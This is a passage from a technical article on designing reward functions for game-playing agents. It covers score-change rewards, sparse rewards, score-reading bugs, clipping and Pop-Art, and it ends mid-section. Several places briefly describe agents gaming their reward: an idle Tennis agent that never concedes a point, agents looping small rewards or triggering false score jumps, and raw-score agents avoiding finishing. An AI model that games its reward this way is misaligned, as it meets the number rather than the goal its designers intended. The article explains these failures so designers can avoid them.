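# Designing reward functions for video-game agents: score change and novelty bonuses

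## What a reward function does in a video game

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action, and the reward function is the rule that computes it. The agent is not told which action would have been better. In a video game, the reward function serves the same purpose as instructions for a human player, since the agent has no other way to tell good play from bad. If the game keeps a score, the designer can start from that, but still has to decide how to turn the score into a reward and whether to add anything to it.

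### The learning loop

Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, is a simple example of this process. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Most researchers run the game through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard software for training and testing agents on Atari games. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, part of the ALE documentation, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. Breaking a brick earns points that depend on its colour, and the player has five lives.

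*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) describes a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, trained to play Breakout and six other Atari games from the screen image. At each step the agent receives the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The agent picks an action, and the emulator repeats it for four frames. The agent then receives the new frames and a reward equal to the change in the game score. In Breakout, this reward is zero on most steps and positive when the ball has just broken a brick. The agent uses the reward to adjust the network, and the loop repeats.

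One run of the game, from a starting state to the point where the software declares it over, is an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation (or state, in the field's vocabulary). What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + … , up to the end of the episode

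Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifty steps from now adds about 0.61 to the return. Researchers grade the finished agent on the undiscounted sum of rewards, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally do better on this measure when they train on the discounted sum.

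DQN derives its policy from value estimates, which forecast the return that would follow each action it could take now. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest forecast. After each step, it adds the reward it has just received to γ times the highest forecast for the new situation. This sum is a better-informed estimate of the return, so DQN adjusts the network slightly to move its earlier forecast towards it.

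The agent learns which action earned a reward by updating its forecasts backward, one step at a time. Suppose the ball is one step away from a brick. The brick breaks, the reward is 1, and the forecast for that situation goes up. The next time the ball is two steps away, the forecast for that situation rises too, because it leads to one with a high forecast, even though the reward on that step is zero. After enough games, the forecast is also high when the paddle hits the ball. In a trained agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, Mnih and colleagues saw the predicted value jump when an enemy appeared, peak as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fall back once the enemy was gone.

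In 2013, DQN averaged 168 points in Breakout after ten million frames of training. A skilled human player had a median score of 31 after about two hours of practice, the best earlier learning method in the comparison scored 6, and random play scored 1.2. Later agents have scored far higher using the same loop.

### Goal, score and reward

People who write about game-playing agents often conflate the goal, the score and the reward. The goal is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, such as clearing the wall in Breakout. The score is what the game's programmers chose to count. The reward is the number that enters the agent's learning rule, and the agent has access to the goal only through this number.

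The goal, the score and the reward can differ even in a game as simple as Breakout, where the points for a brick depend on its colour. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that they could use one learning rate for all seven games. Their agent therefore received the same reward for every brick, although they evaluated it on the game's original score. They acknowledged that changing the rewards this way could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. It evidently did little harm in Breakout, because breaking bricks advances the goal and increases both the score and the reward.

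In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, traps and locked rooms, the player's goal is to win the treasure by finding a way through a maze of chambers, according to the Farama Foundation's *MontezumaRevenge* page. Points come from items the player picks up on the way, so an agent that learns from those points learns to pick up items. Whether it ever gets near the treasure depends on how well the game's programmers placed the items to lead there. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the point of the game.

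Doing nothing is an even simpler case. An agent that never serves the ball in Breakout scores zero, the lowest score possible, but in Tennis a player can lose points, so zero is better than losing. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) compared learning agents with a few trivial ones, and the agent that took no action did best in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape because it never conceded a point. It earned the highest reward in those games without meeting the goal. The ALE has a time limit for such games because a player who never serves in Tennis could otherwise prolong the match indefinitely.

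In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to specify what the agent should achieve and let it work out how. The advice is sound, and score-based rewards mostly follow it. In Breakout, for example, the agent is rewarded for breaking bricks, however it moves the paddle. This approach works poorly when the agent cannot discover the rewarded outcome on its own.

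### Dense and sparse rewards

At the start of training the agent's forecasts are meaningless, so it has to find its first rewards by chance. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest forecast. Mnih and colleagues started with ε at 1, which is purely random play, lowered it steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames, and kept it there.

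In Breakout, random play earns enough reward for the agent to start learning. A paddle that moves at random still hits the ball sometimes and scores an average of 1.2 points a game, so the agent receives a reward roughly once per episode before it has learned anything. Rewards this frequent are called dense. Each one improves the policy a little, and the better policy breaks more bricks, which gives the agent more rewards to learn from.

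A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step, so random play rarely or never finds it. Montezuma's Revenge is the standard example. The first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. The game gives no points for these stages, and a mistake in one can be fatal. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of getting through each stage. If each of the five stages had a one-in-ten chance (a made-up figure), the player would get the key about once in 100,000 attempts. They estimate that uniformly random actions in the real game produce a reward about once every half a million steps.

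They also analyse a toy problem that isolates the difficulty. An agent walks along a cliff of N positions. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. It receives a reward only at the far end. An agent that acts at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to get there once, which is about a thousand steps for N = 10, a million for N = 20 and a billion for N = 30.

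ε-greedy does not escape this arithmetic, and it can make things worse. Until the first reward arrives, every target the agent learns from is zero plus a discounted guess, so the forecasts contain no information about where the key is. The "best" action is then arbitrary, yet with ε at 0.1 the agent follows it nine times out of ten. To leave the habit for several steps in a row, it needs several random draws to come up right in succession. In Montezuma's Revenge it draws from 18 actions, so the chance of departing from the current favourite in one particular way is 0.1/18 per step, or one in 180.

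On Salimans and Chen's figure of half a million steps, an agent that played at random for ten million frames would find the key between five and twenty times, depending on whether a step means a frame or a decision. But DQN spends most of its training at ε = 0.1, where play is no longer random. It also learns by drawing past steps evenly from a memory of the last million frames, so the rare step that carried a reward is no more likely to be drawn than any other. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) reported that every deep reinforcement learning method of the time had failed to learn a successful policy for the game, and attributed this to simple random exploration.

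The score may be a bad reward for Montezuma's Revenge, or it may describe the task well enough but be too hard to find for an agent that starts from scratch. Salimans and Chen's experiment supports the second explanation. They kept the game score as the reward and changed only where the episodes began. A person first recorded one playthrough that scored 71,500 points. The agent then started its games near the end of that recording, and whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts matched the human's score from there on, the starting point moved a little earlier. To learn to reach the first key, for example, the agent starts one jump away from it, then halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull. On the toy cliff, this method cuts the learning time from exponential in N to quadratic. In the full game, the agent reached 74,500 points, the highest published score at that time, after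 about 50 billion frames on 128 graphics processors.

Their remedy needs a human demonstration and an emulator that can jump to any saved moment. Alternatively, the designer can change the reward itself, either by hand-writing extra rewards for progress or by adding novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching situations it has rarely or never seen.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from Atari

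The ALE is a layer of software around Stella, an Atari 2600 emulator. It reads each game's score and detects the end of play, which turns the game into a reinforcement learning problem with a standard set of 18 joystick actions. It can also save and restore the machine's exact state. Emulation is much faster than the original console, which drew 60 frames a second. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues could already emulate up to 6,000 frames a second.

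The ALE became the common benchmark partly because its games suit the purpose. Machado and colleagues give three reasons why they do: the games are varied enough to require general competence, they are interesting and challenging for people, and an independent party made them, so researchers could not design them to favour a particular method. Once many groups had published scores, others had a reason to use the same games. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that most reinforcement learning publications since the ALE's release had used it for their evidence, and uses the ALE itself for that reason. The software is still in active development; according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, version 0.12.0 came out on 29 May 2026.

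Atari games are deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same start always give the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising one long sequence of moves without looking at the screen, as the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page points out. The usual countermeasure is sticky actions, where the emulator has a 25 percent chance of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the previous action. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this was the highest probability at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls. Salimans and Chen's agent, which scored 74,500 points without sticky actions, averaged 10,000 with them. Two scores for the same game, including older ones, are therefore comparable only if both come from the same setting.

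Another limit of the Atari evidence, whatever the settings, is that every game in the standard suite has a score that professional designers tuned for human players. We can learn a good deal from this evidence about how to use such a score, but less about what to do in a game without one.

### The designer's decisions, in order

The designer first decides what to reward. In a game with a score, nearly everyone rewards the change in score at each step. If the reward were the total score, an agent that broke a brick, for example, would be rewarded for it again at every later step.

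Scores differ greatly in scale from game to game. The human player in Mnih and colleagues' comparison scored 18,900 in Q*bert and −3 in Pong. A learning rate that suits rewards of one size may fail badly with rewards of another.

The designer then sets the time horizon through the discount factor and the rule for when an episode ends. The episode rule changes what the agent learns. Breakout doesn't deduct points for a lost ball, so if the episode runs until all five lives are gone, the agent has trouble learning that losing one matters. Some researchers therefore end the training episode at each lost life. Machado and colleagues advise against this because it relies on game-specific information and because later work found it could lower performance.

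After making these choices, the designer can run the agent and see whether it ever receives a reward. If it does so regularly, as in Breakout, there is little reason to add more rewards. If it does not, the designer has to choose between hand-written rewards for progress, which require knowing the route to the key, and a novelty bonus, which does not. The designer must then decide how much weight to give the added reward relative to the game's own.

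Last comes testing, and here the designer has to watch the agent play. The idle Tennis player's reward looked excellent.

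## Turning the score into a reward: why agents receive the change and not the total

A game's score is a running total of everything the player has earned. At each step, a designer can reward the agent with either the score change, which is the score after the step minus the score before it, or the raw score, which is the total at that step. Although a higher total means a better game, an agent that learns from the raw score can come to prefer a worse game to a better one, and it may avoid finishing the game at all.

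### Score changes add up to the final score

Let S₀ be the score at the start of an episode, Sₜ the score after step t, and T the last step. The reward at step t is then Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁, and the undiscounted return is

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) + … + (S_T − S_{T−1}) = S_T − S₀

Adding up the rewards leaves only the final score minus the starting score, because each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot affect the starting score, so the policy with the highest return also has the highest final score. If the agent loses points, those steps carry negative rewards and the sum is still correct.

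An agent can start with a score above zero. Salimans and Chen's agent for Montezuma's Revenge began its games partway through a human's playthrough, when the human had already scored. If the reward is the change in score, an agent in that position earns only the points it adds, whereas rewarding the total would also give it the human's points at every step, whatever it did.

### The raw score counts early points many times

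If the reward at step t is the total score Sₜ, the undiscounted return is S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T. A point scored at step k is part of the total at every step from k to T, so the agent collects it T − k + 1 times. In an episode of a thousand steps, a point scored at the first step adds a thousand times as much to the return as a point scored at the last.

Here are two runs of a ten-step game that starts at zero:

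| | Points scored | Return from score changes | Return from raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10 at step 1 | 10 | 10 points × 10 steps = 100 |
| Run B | 30 at step 9 | 30 | 30 points × 2 steps = 60 |

Run B scores three times as many points as run A, but an agent that learns from raw scores would learn to play like run A. Run B would need more than 50 points at step 9 to earn more reward than run A.

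When the reward is the total score, the number of steps also matters, because the agent receives its whole score again at every step. Suppose the agent holds 10 points and can either finish the level now for 50 more, which ends the episode, or stand still for 100 steps until time runs out. If the reward is the change in score, finishing gives 50 and standing still gives nothing. If the reward is the total score, finishing gives 60 once, while standing still gives 10 at each of the 100 steps, or 1,000 in all.

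The same problem arises in Breakout. An agent rewarded with its total score could play four of its five balls for points and then never serve the fifth. The game cannot end while the last ball is waiting, so the agent would keep receiving its total as reward until the time limit. Serving would only put that reward at risk, unless the agent was good enough to keep the last ball in play.

### What discounting changes

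Agents usually train on the discounted return, which gives the extra rewards less weight because they all come later. Whether this removes the problem depends on whether the episode ends. The derivation below uses only the definitions above and gives the exact size of the effect.

Let G be the discounted return from score changes and H the discounted return from raw scores:

G = (S₁ − S₀) + γ(S₂ − S₁) + γ²(S₃ − S₂) + …

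H = S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + …

Suppose first that play never ends and that γ is below 1. A point scored at step k adds γᵏ⁻¹ to G. To H it adds γᵏ⁻¹ at step k, γᵏ at the next step, γᵏ⁺¹ at the one after, and so on forever. That series sums to γᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γ). Every point therefore counts for more in H than in G by the same factor, 1 / (1 − γ), whenever the agent scored it. The starting score adds a payment of S₀ at every step, which sums to S₀ / (1 − γ). Altogether:

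H = G / (1 − γ) + S₀ / (1 − γ)

The second term is a constant, and the factor in the first term is the same for every policy, so G and H rank policies in the same order. With γ at 0.99, the raw-score return is a hundred times the score-change return plus a constant. In endless play, the raw score is therefore a clumsy reward, but it has the same best policy as the score change.

Now let the episode end at step T. The score-change return loses nothing, because no points would have come after T anyway. The raw-score return loses all the payments of S_T that would have followed, which are worth γᵀS_T + γᵀ⁺¹S_T + …, or γᵀ × S_T / (1 − γ). So

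H = (G + S₀ − γᵀ × S_T) / (1 − γ)

The new term is a penalty for ending the game, in proportion to the points the agent holds when it ends. (In the terms of potential-based shaping, which a later section explains, the raw score times 1 − γ is the score change plus a shaping term whose potential is minus the score, and the trouble is that this potential is not zero when the episode ends.)

The penalty is large at ordinary discount factors. An agent with S points that idles forever collects S / (1 − γ), while one that finishes at once for X more points collects S + X. Finishing is better only if X is greater than γS / (1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 99 times the points already held. An agent with 10 points would need a finishing bonus of more than 990, and an agent with 1,000 points would need more than 99,000, so an agent that has played better has less reason to finish. A time limit reduces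 the penalty but doesn't remove it. In the 100-step example above, discounting at 0.99 lowers the value of standing still from 1,000 to about 634, compared with 60 for finishing.

If the score can fall below zero, using the total as the reward can penalize the agent for continuing to play. An agent five points behind in Tennis would receive −5 at every step until the match ended, and losing may be the quickest way to end it.

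A designer who had to use raw scores could correct them by adding γS_T / (1 − γ) to the last reward, which exactly replaces the rewards that the ending cut off. Using the score change produces the same ranking without this extra code.

Rewarding score changes also introduces a bias under discounting, though a much milder one. The discounted sum no longer equals the final score, because a point counts for less the later it comes. Machado and colleagues describe this as a disincentive to postpone scoring. At γ = 0.99, run A from the table is still worth 10 and run B about 27.7, so B still ranks higher. The ranking would reverse only if γ were below about 0.87. The designer can control this bias by choosing γ, and it doesn't make the agent avoid finishing a level that awards points.

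### Raw scores are also harder to learn from

Even in endless play, where the two rewards agree on the best policy, an agent would have more trouble learning it from raw scores, because most of each score comes from much earlier actions. Suppose an agent has 400 points in Breakout and will break a brick worth one more if its paddle reaches the ball. The score change is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the raw score is 401 or 400. Reaching the ball earns only one of those 401 points, and the total doesn't separate that point from the earlier 400.

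The same problem affects the agent's forecasts of return. With γ at 0.99 and no further scoring, an agent with 400 points would forecast a return of 40,000 if its reward were the raw score. One more brick would raise the forecast to 40,100. A one percent error in the forecast would be about 400, four times the difference the agent needs to detect. If the reward is the change in score, the agent has to distinguish a return of 1 from a return of 0.

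The agent may not be able to see the total score. Mnih and colleagues cropped each frame to a square that roughly covers the playing area, which can cut off the digits at the edge of the screen. Two situations could then look the same to the network while their rewards, if based on the total score, differed by thousands of points, and the network could only predict some average of the two. Using the score change avoids this problem as long as the points for an event depend on what is happening on the screen.

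Raw scores also don't show when something good happened. Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback about an action may arrive many thousands of steps later, so even when the reward is the score change, the agent may have to credit actions from long before it. But that reward is at least zero until the brick breaks and positive when it does, which gives the agent a step to work back from. With raw scores, the reward is positive at every step after the first point. Reward clipping, covered in the next section, would make this worse by turning all those rewards into +1. The agent would then learn to score one point as early as possible and stay alive.

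### How the ALE and Stable-Retro compute the reward

Published work on Atari games follows this convention closely. Mnih and colleagues used the score change as the reward, and Machado and colleagues call it the typical reward. Researchers grade a finished agent on the undiscounted sum of its rewards. The intermediate scores cancel in that sum, leaving the final score that a human player would have seen on the screen.

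The software works the same way. According to its README, the Arcade Learning Environment automatically extracts the score and the end-of-game signal for more than 100 games, so the user doesn't have to find either in the console's memory. The manual's sample agent plays at random, adds up its rewards and prints the sum as its score.

Some Atari games restart by themselves after a while, or when the player presses a button. If a restart set the score back to zero in the middle of an episode, the next score change would wipe out everything the agent had earned. The ALE avoids this by halting the emulation at the end of an episode until the user's program sends a separate reset command, as the Farama Foundation explains in its specification of the environment.

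Stable-Retro, a library that turns games for the Sega Genesis, Super Nintendo, Game Boy and other consoles into learning environments, leaves more work to the designer. According to the Farama Foundation's *Game Integration* page, someone who adds a game writes two small files. The first lists the variables that matter and their addresses in the console's memory. The second specifies how to compute the reward and when the episode ends.

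At each step, the library measures every variable in the reward section, taking either its current value (absolute) or the difference from its previous value (delta). It can then apply an operation to the measurement, such as keeping only the sign. It multiplies a positive result by a coefficient called the reward and a negative result by a coefficient called the penalty. The sum over all variables is the agent's reward for the step. The designer can also add or subtract a fixed amount per step.

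The default measurement is delta for rewards and absolute for end conditions. This makes sense because whether the game is over depends on the current situation, such as having zero lives, while the reward should depend on what has just happened. Changing the reward measurement from delta to absolute would produce the raw-score reward.

JAXAtari, a set of Atari environments for the JAX numerical library, lets the designer supply custom reward functions. Each function receives the previous and current game states, so it can subtract the previous score from the current one.

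### Reading the score correctly

All of this assumes that the program reads the score correctly, but console games store their scores in inconvenient ways. Any reading error becomes part of the reward, and the agent learns from it just as it would from real points. The Farama Foundation's advice to people who add games to Stable-Retro covers most of the problems below.

Some games keep each digit of the score in its own variable. When the score goes from 190 to 200, the hundreds digit rises from 1 to 2, which adds 100 to the reward, and the tens digit falls from 9 to 0, which should subtract 90. The library subtracts the 90 only if the designer has set a penalty coefficient for the tens digit. Without one, the agent receives a reward of 100 instead of 10. The Farama Foundation warns designers to set these penalties.

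**Digits that change on different frames.** A game may also spread the update over several frames. In the same example, the tens digit could fall first, so that the program reads 190, then 100, then 200. The rewards are −90 and +100. They still add up to 10, since the false reading cancels like any other intermediate score. But if the designer clips each reward to the range from −1 to +1, the agent receives −1 and then +1, and the gain disappears. (An agent that acts once every four frames has this problem only when the update straddles two decisions.)

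The Farama Foundation suggests fixing this by using the change in maximum score as the reward, as its integration of *The Guardian Legend* for the NES does. The program stores the highest score so far and rewards the agent only for exceeding it. If the reading drops from 190 to 100, the maximum stays at 190 and the reward is zero. If the reading then rises to 200, the reward is 10.

Tracking the maximum score works only when the false reading is too low. If the hundreds digit changed first, the program would read 190, then 290, then 200. The maximum would jump to 290, the agent would receive 90 points more than it had earned, and its next 90 real points would bring no reward. This method also hides real losses, so it doesn't suit a game like Tennis, where losing points matters. For some games, including the NES version of *1942*, the designer needs a short script that corrects the reading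 itself.

The NES game Arkanoid adds points to the score gradually, according to *RAM addresses*, a page on the speedrunning site TASVideos. The game holds newly earned points in a separate variable and moves them into the score in steps of 10 until the tens digit of the waiting points is zero, then in steps of 100. A gain of 250 points therefore takes seven steps, five of 10 and two of 100. The rewards add up to the right total, but they arrive late and in pieces. If the agent received each piece separately and the designer clipped them, 90 points would count as nine rewards and 300 points as three. The agent would also lose any points the game had not yet moved into the score when the episode ended.

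The designer has to tell Stable-Retro how many bytes the score occupies, which isn't always a convenient number. The score in Super Mario Bros. takes up six. If the length is too short, the program stops tracking progress above a certain score. If it is too long, the program reads neighbouring memory as part of the score, and the total may jump when the game starts to use that memory in a later level. Neither error shows up in the first few minutes of play. The Farama Foundation calls the shorter length the safer choice when in doubt. That seems right for a learning agent, because a missing reward at high scores only stops it from improving, while a huge false reward teaches it to trigger the jump.

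To find the score's length, the designer can set it in memory to the largest value a candidate length can hold, such as 9,999 for four digits, and then score a point in the game. If both the screen and the memory viewer change to 10,000, the score is longer than four digits.

A game may show 2,400 on the screen but store 24, because the last two digits are always zero. An agent that learns only from this score has the same best policy either way, since multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change how policies rank. The factor matters when the designer adds another reward, such as a novelty bonus, or compares the agent's score with a human's.

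A six-digit score counter rolls over to zero at one million. If a player with 999,900 points earns 200, the counter reads 100 and the score change is −999,800, so the agent is heavily punished for scoring. Clipping reduces this penalty to −1 during training, but the final evaluation uses unclipped rewards, which add up to only the few points on the counter. The designer can correct this by detecting an implausibly large drop and adding a million to it, which gives 200 again. Rewarding only increases in the maximum score does not solve the problem, because the counter will hardly ever exceed 999,900 again and the agent will earn almost nothing for the rest of the game. The ALE reads each game's score with code written for that game, so anyone whose agent comes near a counter's limit should check whether that code corrects the rollover.

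The rewards should add up to the score on the screen minus the starting score, so the designer can detect most of these errors by comparing the two. The Stable-Retro editor shows the cumulative reward while a person plays. The Farama Foundation advises playing for a while and through several levels, since many errors only appear later. This test misses false readings that cancel each other out, so the designer should also check the individual rewards.

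### When points are not the aim

A correctly computed score change rewards the agent for maximising the final score. The designer wants this only if a higher score means better play, which may not be true even when the scoring has no bugs. For example, a player might farm points from an enemy that keeps reappearing. The problem is subtler in two-player games, where whoever has more points wins and the margin doesn't matter.

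Go is the best-studied case. Two players place stones on a board, and each gets points for the area they hold at the end. The player who moves second also gets a fixed bonus, usually 7.5 points. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, learned by playing against itself, with one reward for a win and another for a loss, whatever the margin. Its designers could have used the final score difference instead, which would have carried more information than a win or loss alone.

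The standard objection is that these programs compare moves by the average result they expect, so, as *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. In a made-up example, a safe move wins by half a point nine times out of ten and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of +0.4. A risky move wins by 40 points three times out of ten and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +5. A program that maximises the average margin picks the risky move and loses seven games out of ten.

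Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, on a 9 × 9 board to predict the final score difference instead of the winner. They left most of the program alone but removed the shortcuts that end a game once it is won, since a program that plays for points should go on as long as it can gain any. After every 2,000 games of self-play, they trained a new network and had it play 400 games against the current best. The new network replaced the current best only if it won at least 55 percent of those games, so they chose networks by games won even though each had learned to maximise points.

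The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. A larger network, introduced at about 900,000 games, brought no meaningful improvement, and the run ended after 1.4 million games, when 40 rounds in a row had produced no better network. The score-trained program finished about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, which had learned from wins and losses on the same size of board. Elo ratings predict how often each player will win, and with a gap of 1,500 points the weaker player would be expected to win fewer than one game in 5,000.

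It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper. It had a clear advantage in several of the games it lost. In balanced positions, it often played for a larger margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost by attacking too recklessly. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result later.

Pasqualini and colleagues report only one training run on a small board, and part of the gap may come from how hard the target is to learn, not from what it rewards. They mention the common argument that a single point can change the winner and so make training unstable. A perfect player could maximise the margin without giving up any wins, because the move that guarantees the best margin also guarantees a win whenever one is possible. The two goals conflict because real programs cannot predict outcomes with certainty and so average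 over the possibilities. This averaging would produce the overreaching seen in balanced positions, so slow learning alone is unlikely to explain it.

Playing only to win also has a drawback. Once a program is certain to win, it treats all winning moves as equally good, so it gives points away at the end of the game. To avoid this, SAI learns from wins and losses but also estimates how its chance of winning would change if one side had extra points. When it is ahead, it can choose moves as if its opponent had extra points. It then tries to increase its lead while still maximising a probability of winning.

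*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that combines the two aims. It maximises a mixture of its chance of winning and a bonus for points. The bonus levels off as the margin grows, so a huge win is worth little more than a comfortable one. Wu also trains the network to predict the final score and who will own each intersection on the board, using these predictions as extra training targets, not rewards. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, it can learn from the result only that something went wrong, but the error in its ownership prediction shows which corner it misjudged. In Wu's comparison runs, these targets made learning noticeably more efficient, even once the program was about as strong as a human professional.

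In practice, whether the score change is a suitable reward depends on whether a player can risk losing the game to win by more. The score change measures the margin of victory, but it still works well in Pong, where a player mostly wins the match by winning as many rallies as possible. In a strategy game where a leading player can gamble an army for a bigger victory, an agent rewarded for score change could learn to take that gamble.

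The designer could reward only the win, but this is much easier in Go than in most video games. When a program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even two beginners produce a reward each time. A lone agent in a long adventure game may never win. The Farama Foundation says the ideal reward is one point for beating the game, since an agent can maximise it only by doing so. But it advises against this reward because current algorithms cannot make progress with one so hard to get.

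## Setting the scale and the time horizon of the reward

A designer who rewards the change in score must also choose how to scale the rewards before the agent learns from them, and a discount factor, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best, but it can stop the agent from finding that policy. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best.

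### Why one learning rate does not fit every score

In Pong every reward is +1 or −1, while in Ms. Pac-Man a single ghost can bring 1,600 points. A basic learning rule adjusts the network in proportion to the error in its predictions, and the learning rate sets the proportion. One unpredicted reward produces an error of 1 in Pong and up to 1,600 in Ms. Pac-Man. A learning rate that suits Pong therefore causes changes in Ms. Pac-Man large enough that they can destroy what the network has learned, while a rate small enough for Ms. Pac-Man barely changes the network in Pong.

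The mismatch is even greater in the lower layers of the network, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues show in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). The adjustment to a lower layer is the forecast error multiplied by the weights above it. Both grow with the size of the numbers the network has to output, so doubling every reward quadruples the adjustment. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games and recorded the typical size of its gradients, which are the adjustments before the learning rate scales them. With unmodified score changes, these sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million, even excluding the most extreme 5 percent of games.

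How much the scale of the reward matters depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. Adam, a common choice, divides each adjustment by a running measure of its recent size, so multiplying every reward by a constant has little effect. In the experiments in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), Adam seemed to compensate for much of the difference in scale for an agent with a single value output. A similar agent trained with plain gradient descent played about as badly as a random one at every learning rate tried.

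### Reward clipping and what it loses

Mnih and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only the sign of each reward. Atari points are whole numbers, so this limits each reward to the range from −1 to +1, hence the name reward clipping. It works only on score changes, because a clipped total would stay at +1 after the first point. According to Machado and colleagues, some earlier agents divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they received. This preserves the ratios between rewards but assumes that the first one is typical. In Ms. Pac-Man, the first reward is usually for a pellet, and a ghost can still be worth 160 times as much after the division.

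In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping removes the difference in value between ghosts and pellets. Arcade History's *Ms. Pac-Man [Model CX2675]*, a page on the Atari 2600 cartridge, lists 10 points for a pellet and 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 for the first to fourth ghost. Four ghosts are therefore worth 3,000 points, 75 times as much as four pellets. (Van Hasselt and colleagues give a pellet 25 points, which would make the ratio 30.) After clipping, four ghosts and four pellets are each worth 4 points in total. An agent trained on clipped rewards has no reason to chase ghosts, which run away, unless it can catch them faster than it can eat pellets.

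An agent trained on clipped rewards in effect maximises how often it scores. This changes nothing in Pong. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simplified Bowling game with one throw, where clipping makes knocking over one pin as good as knocking over all ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents clipping as part of the DQN recipe, and describes it as often acceptable for learning robust behaviour but different from optimising the game's score.

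### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets as the agent learns

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed to leave the rewards alone and normalise the values the network learns to predict. The network outputs a normalised number n, and the forecast in points is σn + μ, where μ is a running average of recent targets and σ measures their spread. (A target is the improved estimate towards which the agent adjusts its forecast.) Each new target Y triggers three operations:

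1. Update μ and σ to take account of Y.
2. Rescale the weights of the network's last layer so that every forecast in points stays exactly as it was.
3. Adjust the network towards the normalised target, (Y − μ)/σ.

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 5 for some situation, which is a forecast of 50 points. A run of high scores then raises μ to 20 and σ to 60. Without the second step, the same output would now mean 320 points, although the agent has learned nothing new about that situation. The second step changes the output to 0.5, which again means 50 points. Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

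A small experiment isolates the value of preserving the outputs. The network had to read binary numbers, nearly all of them below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a very small learning rate to stay stable on the large examples, and it hardly improved between them. Rescaling without preserving the outputs allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but errors on ordinary numbers rose sharply after each large one. Pop-Art avoided both problems. RMSprop, an optimiser that normalises adjustments much as Adam does, did no better than plain gradient descent, so a good optimiser is probably not enough when large rewards are rare.

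On the Atari games, gradient sizes varied by a factor of less than a hundred with Pop-Art, compared with almost ten thousand with clipping. The effect on scores was mixed, with Pop-Art doing at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. Its average advantage was 34 points on a scale where random play is 0 percent and a human tester is 100, but the median was only 0.4. Large gains in games such as Centipede and Gopher pulled up the average. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more.

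In Time Pilot, a shooting game, the Pop-Art agent, trained on actual points, scored lower than an agent trained on clipped rewards, which could not tell 10 points from 1,600. The Pop-Art agent learned to destroy the mothership quickly, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the difference to the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, both agents optimise only the next dozen or so seconds, and destroying the mothership is a better strategy over that period than over a whole game. Clipping made the mothership's reward no larger than the others, so the clipped agent was not drawn to it.

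Pop-Art also helps less when rewards are too small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared A2C, a standard learning algorithm, with and without Pop-Art on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, plain A2C scored about 0.002 and the Pop-Art version 0.996. With rewards divided by 1,000, both stayed near random play. At the normal scale, the Pop-Art version scored slightly lower than plain A2C, 0.975 against 0.993.

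### Compressing the forecasts

Pohlen and colleagues also keep the game's own rewards, but compress the forecasts with a fixed function:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

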